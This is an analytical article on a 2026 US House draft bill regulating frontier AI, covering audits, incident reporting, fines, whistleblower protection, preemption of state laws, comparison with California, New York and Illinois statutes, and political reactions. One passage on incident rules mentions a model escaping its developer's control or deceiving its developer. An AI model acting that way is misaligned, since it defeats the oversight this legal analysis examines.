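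Under the draft's standard for that judgment, risk mitigation was acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If an auditor thought a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a simple calculation would put the expected loss at $10 billion, and the safeguards would be acceptable if the auditor expected larger benefits than that. The definition did not prescribe a formula, so an auditor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But it set no maximum risk, so a model with larger anticipated benefits could pose more danger and still pass. It also did not settle how to compare deaths with economic gains or whether benefits to the company's shareholders counted.

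If the IVO's audit found that a company had broken its own framework, the company would have been in violation of section 111 and faced daily fines and a possible court order. If the company had followed its framework but the framework was inadequate, the IVO would have recommended corrective action and reported to CAISI. The company would then have had 30 days to tell CAISI what it had done or planned to do, and to include the IVO's opinion on whether that was enough. Within two more weeks, it would have had to describe to the IVO the actions it had taken, "if any".

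Section 112 contained no fine for failing an audit or ignoring its recommendations. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for not hiring an auditor, denying the auditor access, failing to file or keep the required reports, or misrepresenting something important in them. CAISI could order another audit to check whether a company had made the recommended changes.

The draft could also be read more strictly, because it required CAISI's regulations to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only an auditor could lose a licence, but elsewhere in the section "corrective action" means changes by a developer. CAISI might have used the phrase to make some recommendations binding. A company would probably have answered that the penalty clause did not mention recommendations.

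### Whistleblowers, money and attorneys general

Section 113 protected people who reported an "AI violation", a breach of federal law related to AI. It applied to employers generally and protected contractors and former staff too. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, go to federal court. A worker who won would get their job back and twice the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Section 113 had no expiry date, but once sections 111 and 112 lapsed, there would have been fewer federal AI rules whose violation workers could report.

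The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times CAISI's current funding, which Trahan's office puts at $15 million. Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate vote. The draft also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, and let the Commerce Department pay its experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

CAISI would have needed those experts quickly. The department would have had 60 days to establish the center under the new law and three more months to appoint a director. That could have left about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and approve enough auditors before the companies' deadline.

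State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and those who did could sue for the same fines and court orders as the federal attorney general. This would have given the rules dozens of possible enforcers, but a state could not sue a company over violations already at issue in a federal case, and a later federal case would pause the state's. The Justice Department could therefore stop a state from pursuing a case by filing its own, which would be a serious weakness under an administration reluctant to act against AI companies.

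Another possible problem was that Section 102, on CAISI's duties, barred governments from using information that companies gave CAISI under that section to regulate those companies. The drafters probably had voluntary testing in mind. But the section also listed reviewing audit reports among CAISI's duties, so a company might have argued that regulators could not use its audit report against it.

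### Comparison with the three state laws

The sponsors drew much of section 111 from state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third law to follow the same template.

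SB 315 was not yet law when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June. The Illinois legislature had passed it by 29 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), but Governor JB Pritzker signed it only on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file basic information with the state from January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028. If Congress had passed the June draft before the end of 2026, federal audits would have started slightly earlier than those in Illinois.

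| | June draft | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights reportable without injury | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | Not required | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly |
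| Outside audit | Every six months | None | None | Yearly |
| Published audit report | No | No audit | No audit | Yes, redacted |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million, counted daily | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law | No | Yes | No whistleblower section | Yes |

The draft's framework requirements are nearly identical to those in the three states' laws, but the draft was clearly stronger on incidents. Under all three state laws, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model. The developer also doesn't have to report a model that escapes its control without hurting anyone, unless the model did so by deceiving the developer in a way that showed increased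 catastrophic risk. However, the draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow.

The draft's audits would also have been more demanding than those in Illinois, where the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law. But Illinois requires the company to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. Under the draft, the reports would have gone to CAISI and the attorneys general who had opted in, and the public would have seen only aggregate findings. Illinois also bars a company from tying its auditor's pay to the result, while the draft left conflicts of interest to CAISI's regulations.

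Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists New York's maximum fine as $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same figure. Under the draft's daily count, a violation that lasted more than a few days could have led to a larger total fine.

The draft was weakest on what happens inside companies. In California, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The draft required CAISI to set up a confidential channel for such reports but did not require anyone to use it. It prohibited false statements by companies only in the reports they filed after an audit and, if the company knew the statement was false, in model reports. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company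 makes them, except those made in reasonable good faith. Section 113 also lacked California's protection for staff who report a danger when nobody has broken a law, a protection that whistleblower groups had defended in December 2025. But it covered many more workers than California's law, which protects only staff responsible for the relevant risks.

All three states let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting law that is substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's own, so that a company following the federal law also satisfies the state's. The draft might well have qualified in California, where the deadline is also 15 days. It would have had difficulty in New York and Illinois, where the deadline is 72 hours, and Illinois also requires the federal law to include equivalent audits. If the sponsors had adopted the 72-hour deadline, companies could have avoided much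 of the duplicate reporting without Congress overriding any state law.

### Keeping a dangerous model off the market

Demand Progress and the other signers of the June letter called the audit rules and the role for state attorneys general "legitimate proposals". But they objected that the draft still would not require a single company to "make its product safe or keep a dangerous product off the market".

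They were right about the draft's direct requirements. The draft did not set a safety standard for models to meet before release, and developers would not have needed CAISI's permission to release them. If an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company could still have released the model, and it would have owed no fine under section 112 as long as it met its reporting duties.

The signers overlooked that the draft could have kept a dangerous model off the market by holding a company to its own framework. Suppose a company had written that it would not release any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Releasing one anyway would have violated section 111, and a court could have ordered the company to comply, which might have meant withdrawing the model. But the company could have avoided this by loosening the threshold in its framework on Monday, releasing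 the model on Tuesday and publishing the new framework up to four weeks later.

The Commerce Department might have closed this gap. Section 111 would have let it issue regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk, and a determined secretary could have tried to use them to set minimum safety standards. Companies would probably have argued in court that the section only required them to explain and follow their own approach. The department's power to issue these regulations would also have expired after three years.

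The signers' objection that the draft would not keep dangerous models off the market applies equally to the three state laws. California, New York and Illinois also let companies choose their own thresholds and then hold the companies to their frameworks. Illinois does forbid large developers to release a frontier model without a current filing, but the filing consists mainly of ownership and contact details, and the fine for not having one is $1,000 a day. The signers' next objection, that the draft would take away the states' power to act on these risks in future, is stronger. A state might one day want to prohibit the release of models that fail a safety test, which none of the three laws does.

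## How the draft would have barred state laws

Section 121 of the June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred states, cities and counties from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing rules "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A state could not, for example, have set its own safety test for new AI models. The section begins with a finding that the development of AI models affects the national economy and international competitiveness, and therefore needs "uniform Federal oversight".

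Section 121 would have barred states from passing new laws or keeping old ones in effect, as well as from enforcing them. The 2025 moratorium dealt only with enforcement, but it covered a much broader subject and would have lasted longer. Read literally, the word "establish" in section 121 would have stopped a legislature from passing a law in the ban's second year even if the law took effect only after the ban expired.

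The word "specifically" would have caused the most argument. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who favours a federal framework but opposed the draft as written, notes that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he considers the phrase narrower than "related to" but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", which appears in the federal law on spam email. Under the spam law, a court asks whether the state law names the forbidden subject. Under section 121, it might also have asked what the state law does in practice. A state whose law affected training only as a side effect could have pointed to the finding, which gives the section's purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. That wording suggests that a law's aim matters.

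### What counts as developing a model

The draft defined a model as the set of weights that a machine-learning process calculates from training data. An app or website built around those weights was not part of the model. Development meant what a developer does to the model before deployment, and deployment meant making the model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would have counted as the developer of the new version. Each time a company retrained a model after its first release, a new period of development would therefore have begun, and the ban would have stopped states from making rules specifically about that work.

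Section 121 also defined deployment more broadly than the draft did for the federal duties. For those duties, a company deployed a frontier model only when it made the model available to a third party, and sharing it for testing did not count. Section 121 had neither limit, so a company that let its own engineers use a new model might already have "deployed" it. If so, a state could have regulated that internal use. The company would probably have argued that deployment ordinarily means release to customers.

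Bullock calls the preemption "sweeping". A blog post in reply, Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, calls it extremely narrow and complains that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The difference matters because state laws often treat anyone who builds an AI product as a developer, even a company that rents its model from someone else. Under section 121, that company would have been working with a model already deployed, so states could still have regulated the company.

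The ban would have been broader than the blog implies when it points out that only a few companies build cutting-edge models. The draft's definition of a model had no minimum size, so a bank that trains a small model to score loan applications would have been a developer, as would a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records.

#### Smaller models and other risks

The federal safety duties would have applied only to frontier models whose developers passed the revenue minimum. For all other models, section 121 of the draft would have removed state rules on development without adding federal safety duties.

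The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defends this as relief for small companies. It objects that a California law on disclosing training data applies to startups and frontier laboratories alike, and says the draft would concentrate such reporting at the frontier. That explains the exemption for startups, but not why the draft would also exempt one of the world's largest companies whenever it trained a model below the frontier threshold, such as one that screens job applicants.

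Even for frontier models, section 121 would have blocked some state laws without a federal replacement. The draft's federal duties concerned catastrophic risk, so if a state had required developers to test frontier models for racial bias before release, that law would have been blocked with no federal equivalent. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" some state laws and "preempt" others. Section 121 would have blocked both groups in the same way, but the draft offered a federal substitute only for the first.

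In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. That description fits the catastrophic risks of frontier models, where companies would have had federal duties that states could not add to. For smaller models and other risks, the draft would have restricted state laws without imposing federal duties.

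#### The decision to release a model

Section 121 counted "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety or capability thresholds as part of development. The draft left the regulation of deployment to the states, so without those words a state could have argued that a rule about release regulates deployment. The wording would have prevented states from telling developers which dangerous abilities to test for before release, or which results were good enough. Each company would have continued to decide both for itself, subject to its own framework and, for large frontier developers, an auditor's advice.

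A state might have tried to get around this by banning companies from offering a model that had failed a test. The draft protected state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, which seems to include offering a model to the public. However, a company could obey the ban only by testing the model before release. Bullock expects courts to disregard such wording, as the Supreme Court did when California presented a rule for slaughterhouses as a ban on selling meat. That outcome is more likely, although the express protection for deployment would have given the state a reasonable argument.

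### What the states would have kept

Section 121 did not apply to remedies under the common law, which judges develop case by case, or to state laws "of general applicability", a term the draft did not define. Trahan's office cites laws on civil rights, the workplace, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material as examples of such laws, and says that people could still bring product liability claims.

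These laws can affect how companies build models, because a developer that knows it may have to pay for injuries has a reason to train its models carefully, even if no state tells it how. But ARI points out that the record of a model's training is often the only evidence of what went wrong. Section 121 would have stopped states from making AI developers keep such records in advance. An injured person could still have demanded them in a lawsuit, but that would have been little help if the company had never kept them.

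The protection for lawsuits was also incomplete. It limited only section 121, so a company could still have argued, as Honda did over airbags, that a verdict under state law conflicted with the purpose of federal rules elsewhere in the Act.

States could also have kept regulating how companies offer and use AI products. The law firm McGuireWoods therefore expected little change for most businesses, because their obligations under state employment, privacy, healthcare and financial law mostly concern how they use AI. Section 121 preserved the powers the draft gave state attorneys general, along with state laws supporting those powers. A state could, for example, have set rules on how its attorney general's staff store companies' incident reports.

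### One law barred and one law kept

Suppose a state passes two laws to regulate AI tutors for schoolchildren. One, a training law, requires anyone who trains a model for use in schools to remove violent material from the training data. The other, a notice law, requires any company that offers an AI tutor to remind pupils that they are talking to a machine.

Section 121 would have barred the training law. A developer filters the data to produce the model, before anyone can use it, so the law regulates development, and does so specifically because it covers nothing else. It isn't a general law, since it singles out people who train AI models, and it doesn't involve the attorney general's powers under the Act. The state could not have avoided this result by showing that a tutoring model is far too small for the federal rules.

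The draft would not have barred the notice law, which applies to companies offering a product that contains a model. A company can comply by putting a sentence on the screen. Even a company that trained the model itself would not have to change how it did so.

The answer is less certain if the state also bans tutors that tell children violent stories. The ban still applies to the product, but ARI argues that developers can fix a dangerous model only by changing how they train it. *Out of Control* answers that companies can also filter a model's output, give it standing instructions or have people review conversations. These methods are probably enough for a tutor, and a state that let companies choose their method would have had a good case.

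If filters did not work well enough, the company might have had to retrain the model. The Future of Privacy Forum writes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its comparison of the draft with state laws, that the line between development and deployment is harder to draw when a law requires changes to training or testing before release. Bullock thinks courts would probably block a law if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models. On that view, a law's survival could depend on how well filters worked at the time.

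### When the ban would have started and ended

Section 121 had no start date, so it would have taken effect as soon as the Act became law, though some of the federal duties could have started much later.

| Provision | Latest start | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state development laws | Enactment | 3 years after enactment |
| Reports on new frontier models | Enactment | 3 years after enactment |
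| CAISI's channel for incident reports | 180 days after enactment | 3 years after enactment |
| Published risk frameworks | 1 year after enactment | 3 years after enactment |
| Outside audits | 1 year after enactment | 3 years after enactment |
| Whistleblower protection | Enactment | None |

For up to a year, no law would have required large developers to publish a risk framework, even in California, which already required one. Developers would have had to report on new models from the start, but those reports were to cover risk assessments made under a framework that companies did not yet need to have. The ban on state laws would have continued even if CAISI had taken longer than a year to license any auditors. The sponsors could have avoided most of this gap by delaying section 121 until the federal duties were in force.

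Section 102, which gave CAISI its legal basis, would have expired on the same day as the ban, while several of the draft's workforce programmes would have run for four or five years. Trahan's office says the deadline on preemption would force Congress to stay involved and to consider new court rulings and changes in the technology.

If Congress had done nothing, AI companies would have lost their protection from state laws on the same day that the public lost the federal audits. The shared date might have encouraged another compromise. But each section had its own expiry clause, so a later Congress could have renewed the ban and let the audits lapse.

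The draft did not specify what would happen to existing state laws after the ban expired. Most would probably have come back into force, because preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. But states would still have lacked any laws that the ban had kept them from passing. Bullock worries more about these missing laws than about the existing ones, and expects that without the ban, states would respond to more capable models by passing stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

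### Limits on suing auditors and using CAISI's information

Section 112 would have removed some of the state-law claims that section 121 left alone. If a catastrophic risk from a frontier model became a disaster, the section would have barred lawsuits under state or federal law against the licensed auditor that had checked the model. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the representatives of those who died, could still have sued the auditor, in federal court and for "willful misconduct".

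People suing an auditor would have needed "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not have demanded documents from the auditor until it had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. An auditor that had followed the Act and CAISI's rules could not have been guilty of willful misconduct. The draft's definition of misconduct came from a public health law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments, and still referred to a "covered countermeasure" given to the victim.

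Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might have agreed to audit models whose failure could cost billions of dollars. But the exception to that protection covered only death and physical injury. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could still have sued the developer but not the auditor, even if the auditor had deliberately lied about the model's safeguards.

Section 102 would have barred both states and the federal government from using information that companies had given CAISI to regulate them. This seems to conflict with the power of state attorneys general to receive reports and sue over violations.

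The conflict is easy to resolve for incident reports, because the bar covered only information given under section 102, and companies would have submitted incident reports under section 111. Audit reports are harder, because CAISI would have reviewed them under section 102. But under that section, CAISI also had to refer problems found in audits to the federal attorney general for enforcement, which would be pointless if the government could not use the reports. A court would therefore probably have let attorneys general use audit reports to enforce the Act.

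It is more doubtful that states could have used the reports to enforce their own laws. If an audit of a frontier model had revealed that the developer's chatbot was leaking customers' data, and a state had relied on the audit report to sue under its privacy law, the developer could have argued that the state was using CAISI's information to regulate it. The exceptions in section 121 would not have helped the state, because they did not limit section 102.

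Attorneys general would also have received less than the sponsors suggested. According to Trahan's office, they could opt in to receive "all non-public information" from the transparency and auditing provisions. Under the House text, they would have received incident reports, any reports on risks from internal use, and auditors' reports. They would not have received the response each company had to send CAISI after a regular audit, so an attorney general could have known what the auditor recommended but not what the company had done about it.

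## Support and opposition in the first two weeks

Obernolte and Trahan defended their draft on the day they released it in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that companies build the most advanced AI systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so a person's protection should not depend on their zip code. They credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work on frontier models and said they wanted to extend the core of that work to every American while giving developers a single set of rules. They also argued that an AI law would survive changes of government only if "it's written by both parties".

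The sponsors wanted a framework durable enough for a technology that will shape the country "for decades", but under the draft, the ban on state laws and most of the safety duties would have lapsed after three years. They did not mention the expiry date in the article. Elsewhere, Trahan's office presented it as a way to make Congress return to the subject, and Erin Houchin said that the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged". Both aims could be met only if Congress renewed the law on time.

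Of the four members who joined the sponsors, only Houchin used her statement to defend overriding state laws, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte. Scott Franklin pointed to his work to increase CAISI's funding, Suhas Subramanyam wanted to start a bipartisan conversation, and Scott Peters warned that the draft would not address some problems.

Bullock reports that Trahan, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, gave Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as her reason for supporting the bill. *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, by Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, recounts that Anthropic had told the government about Mythos in April and considered it too dangerous for public release. Steidler called the draft arguably the most consequential action Congress had ever taken on AI. That was generous, since six members had published the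 draft and no committee had considered it.

### The response in Congress

Three of Trahan's fellow Democrats objected within hours. On 4 June Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who chair a group of House Democrats working on AI policy, said they did not support the draft "as it currently stands". In *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026), they gave one general reason, that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They did not mention preemption or name anything the draft lacked. They added that many of the organisations they had consulted did not think the draft could be a basis for productive talks.

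Lieu was slightly more specific the following Tuesday, telling reporters there were "a lot of issues it does not cover". He also said the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Bullock thought the commission's criticism was misguided because most federal AI bills introduced so far were much less ambitious than this one.

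Party politics may also have played a part. House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterm elections, and Trahan's deal with a Republican conflicted with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Obernolte had more standing in his party, as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee, but Republican leaders did not commit to the draft either. Speaker Mike Johnson said he had not reviewed the draft and that the House would take up AI legislation once it could agree on a package. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

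Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House wanted preemption but had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Two days before the draft's release, Trump had signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government testing. The sponsors, by contrast, were proposing compulsory audits and daily fines. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption needs votes from both parties even with the administration's support. By mid-June the sponsors had a compromise between two members, but neither party had shown any sign of adopting it.

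### Trade groups

Technology trade groups welcomed the draft, mostly because it would create a national standard. NetChoice called it "a great start" and also liked the planned study of government pressure on AI companies over content. But it wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to the rules on sharing data, which it said could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. Only the largest developers would have had to open their records to auditors, so the audits would have affected few entrepreneurs.

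Linda Moore, president of TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the draft should advance a long-overdue conversation about national rules, but she did not endorse the text. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the bill and said Congress "must set a national standard", according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

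Human resources managers had a smaller stake. Their association called the draft an important contribution to the debate, and used the same words for a separate Democratic bill, the Sectoral AI Governance Act (SHRM, 2026).

### Opponents of preemption

Most of the draft's critics objected mainly to its ban on state laws. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, said the ban could block state rules on privacy, discrimination and AI safety. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called restricting the states a "generational mistake" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*.

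ARI had begun campaigning against preemption before the text came out. With Demand Progress, Public Citizen and others, it had spent a month gathering thousands of petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, and it launched advertisements there in the week of the release.

At an ARI press conference the next week, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argued against preemption. She said that self-government requires people to be able to respond "in real time" to a technology this important, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). On this view, even a strict federal law should leave states free to add to it.

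#### Unions

Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union answered the draft with a "Hard no". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called the draft a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies and said it gave billionaires "free rein". They didn't mention its safety duties or fines, which would have fallen mainly on very large companies.

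They also did not mention the workforce title, although the sponsors had devoted much of their article to jobs. That title dealt mostly with research and disclosure, and would have put few limits on employers' use of AI. Unions had asked for such limits. In May the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had joined a letter warning that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. The signers, whose letter appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), wanted any federal law to set minimum protections that states could exceed. The June draft offered workers few such protections, but it would have left states free to regulate how employers use AI.

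#### State officials

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

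In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised and published, the legislators wrote that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework" in their place. This is overstated, because section 111 of the draft contains a federal replacement for Bores and Gounardes's own law. The criticism does fit the letter's other examples, which include rules on training models with copyrighted work and on preventing discrimination in hiring and housing. The legislators also predicted that companies would use the clause overriding state laws to challenge laws in court that its drafters had not meant to block.

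The signers were a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Twenty-eight were from Vermont, one was from California, and none were from Texas or Florida. More than 260 legislators had signed a similar letter against the moratorium in June 2025, and 51 of them signed again, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Still, the opposition extended beyond Democrats and beyond the three states with frontier AI laws.

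Governors and attorneys general had made their best-known objections before the draft existed. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, as their national association, NAAG, announced in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also rejected the ban and that Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, praised its removal. These officials were objecting to broader proposals than the June draft. Attorneys general in particular might have judged the draft differently, because it would have let them enforce the federal rules.

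### Critics of the federal rules

Some opponents also thought the draft's federal rules were too weak. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said in *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* that the draft would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state". In Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy*, Isabel Sunderland objected that it would block the states without putting strong federal protections in place.

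Public Citizen listed what the draft left out, including discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions, deepfakes and the growing concentration of the AI market. Its AI policy counsel, J.B. Branch, also doubted that the government would have the staff to enforce the rules, and said that without that staff they would be "just words on paper". The draft authorised more money for CAISI but could not guarantee it.

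Some of the omissions had political reasons. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was already considering a separate package on children's safety, and Republican lawmakers had turned against rules on algorithmic bias. The omissions mattered more for harms that come from how a company trains its model than for companion chatbots and deepfakes, which states could still have regulated as products.

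### Support for the federal rules without the preemption

Several people who work on the dangers of advanced AI liked the federal duties but opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and supported the private auditors. But he said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test, the sponsors could have fixed the draft by adding federal protections or narrowing the ban. The Alliance later signed the Demand Progress letter.

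Bullock made the most detailed case for this position in a July article. Bullock called the draft "by far the best federal framework for frontier AI safety" that anyone had publicly introduced, but concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

The praise is largely for the power to write regulations that the draft would have given the Commerce Department. California's law lets a company comply by publishing a vague safety framework, and Bullock cites Musk's company xAI as one that has published only a cursory description of its practices. The department could have set a minimum quality for these documents. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by going easy on their clients. Under the draft, CAISI could have written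 rules on conflicts of interest and withdrawn a lax auditor's licence.

Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise before it needs it. On 12 June, during the debate over the draft, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes this as a sign that, unless Congress provides a proper procedure, the government will handle dangerous models through improvised decisions, with little protection for the company concerned. The argument depends on the Commerce Department being willing to use its new powers well, and Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown little interest in AI safety.

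Bullock thought that exchanging the three state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise", and that most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate a draft clearly limited to that. But the ban in section 121 was broader. It also put at risk other laws with strong support, such as those on child safety, and the draft offered their supporters nothing in exchange. Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the audits and the whistleblower protection, but neither change would have narrowed the ban.

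### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption argued mainly that state laws were becoming a patchwork. A company that offers AI nationally has to obey the law wherever it has customers. If the laws differ, it can make a separate version for each state or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which in effect lets one legislature decide for the whole country. It also has to pay lawyers to read each new law, even one that requires nothing new. In the worst case, two states make contradictory demands, and no single product is legal in both.

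The best evidence for preemption would be state laws that contradict each other. The sponsors' article and the June statements from NetChoice and TechNet gave no example of two such laws and no estimate of what it costs to comply with differing state laws. In 2025 NetChoice said there were more than 1,000 state bills "to regulate American AI development", but most of those bills failed, and many had nothing to do with development.

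In their article, the sponsors treated two problems as one. They complained that protections existed "only in a handful of states" and that innovators had to navigate "dozens of different legal regimes". The handful of states had laws on frontier safety, but the dozens of regimes came mainly from laws on the use of AI, which the draft would have left in place.

The three state laws set different rules for frontier developers, but the rules don't conflict. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, for example, meets all three deadlines. The draft would have required broader and more frequent audits than Illinois does, so the largest developers might have spent more under the national standard than under the state laws. Smaller developers would have saved money, because the ban would have freed them from California's rule on disclosing training data and the draft would have imposed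 no new safety duties on them.

Demand Progress and the other signers of the 18 June letter replied that the patchwork "has not materialized" and that the few regulatory bills to pass were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". They cited no evidence for this, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois support them. Zweifel-Keegan found the draft's own rules "remarkably similar" in scope to all three, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois as substantially identical to California's, which suggests that legislators matched them deliberately.

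The reply is much too strong as a description of state AI law in general. States passed more than 250 AI laws between January 2025 and the middle of 2026, which is hard to call an "exceedingly small number" even after excluding those that bind only the state itself. The chatbot laws do differ, but that helps the sponsors very little, since most of their rules govern products and the draft would have left those in place.

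The sponsors' argument was stronger for future state laws than for existing ones. Illinois had already added audits to the template it took from California, and another state could add something harder to reconcile with the rest. Bullock also expects stricter state laws, but sees them as a reason to let states keep legislating, because the models will be more dangerous by then and states have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has.

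## The letter of 18 June 2026

Two days after the state legislators wrote to Congress asking it to reject the preemption clause, Demand Progress and its co-signers sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the whole Act. The signers liked parts of the Act but still asked Congress to reject it.

### The argument

The signers conceded at the start that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions", naming its work on federal standards, its support for workforce training and AI literacy, and its transparency rules for the largest developers. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, the education provisions included scholarships, grants for research on teaching AI in schools, and up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community colleges and technical schools. The signers wrote that the draft "asks for" transparency, which if anything understates the rules, since the draft would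 have required transparency and fined companies that did not comply.

The signers argued that Congress could pass all of this separately "whenever it likes". The argument has some merit, because the sponsors had built the draft partly out of existing bipartisan bills. DLA Piper's *US Federal* gives the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act as an example, but calls it "longstanding", which suggests that such bills are harder to pass than the signers implied. The duties on frontier developers would probably have been the hardest to pass alone, since the sponsors were offering them in exchange for preemption.

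The signers called the ban on state laws "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping". They described the ban as the industry's next attempt after its defeats over the budget and defence bills, and denied that it was narrower. It was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which was not limited to the development of models. They also called the defence bill measure "near-identical" to the moratorium, though nobody outside the negotiations had seen its wording.

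Next, they described the states as "the only enforcers in the country" protecting the public from AI. This is an exaggeration. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly share intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's verified request. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from August 2026, also describes federal prosecutions over AI-generated images of child abuse. For most other harms from AI, though, the states had done more than Congress.

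The signers argued mainly that the line between development and deployment "falls apart". They said a company can stop a model from doing something dangerous only by training it not to, so a state rule against models helping users build biological weapons is in effect a rule about training. They cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which they read as treating output filters as a thin last defence.

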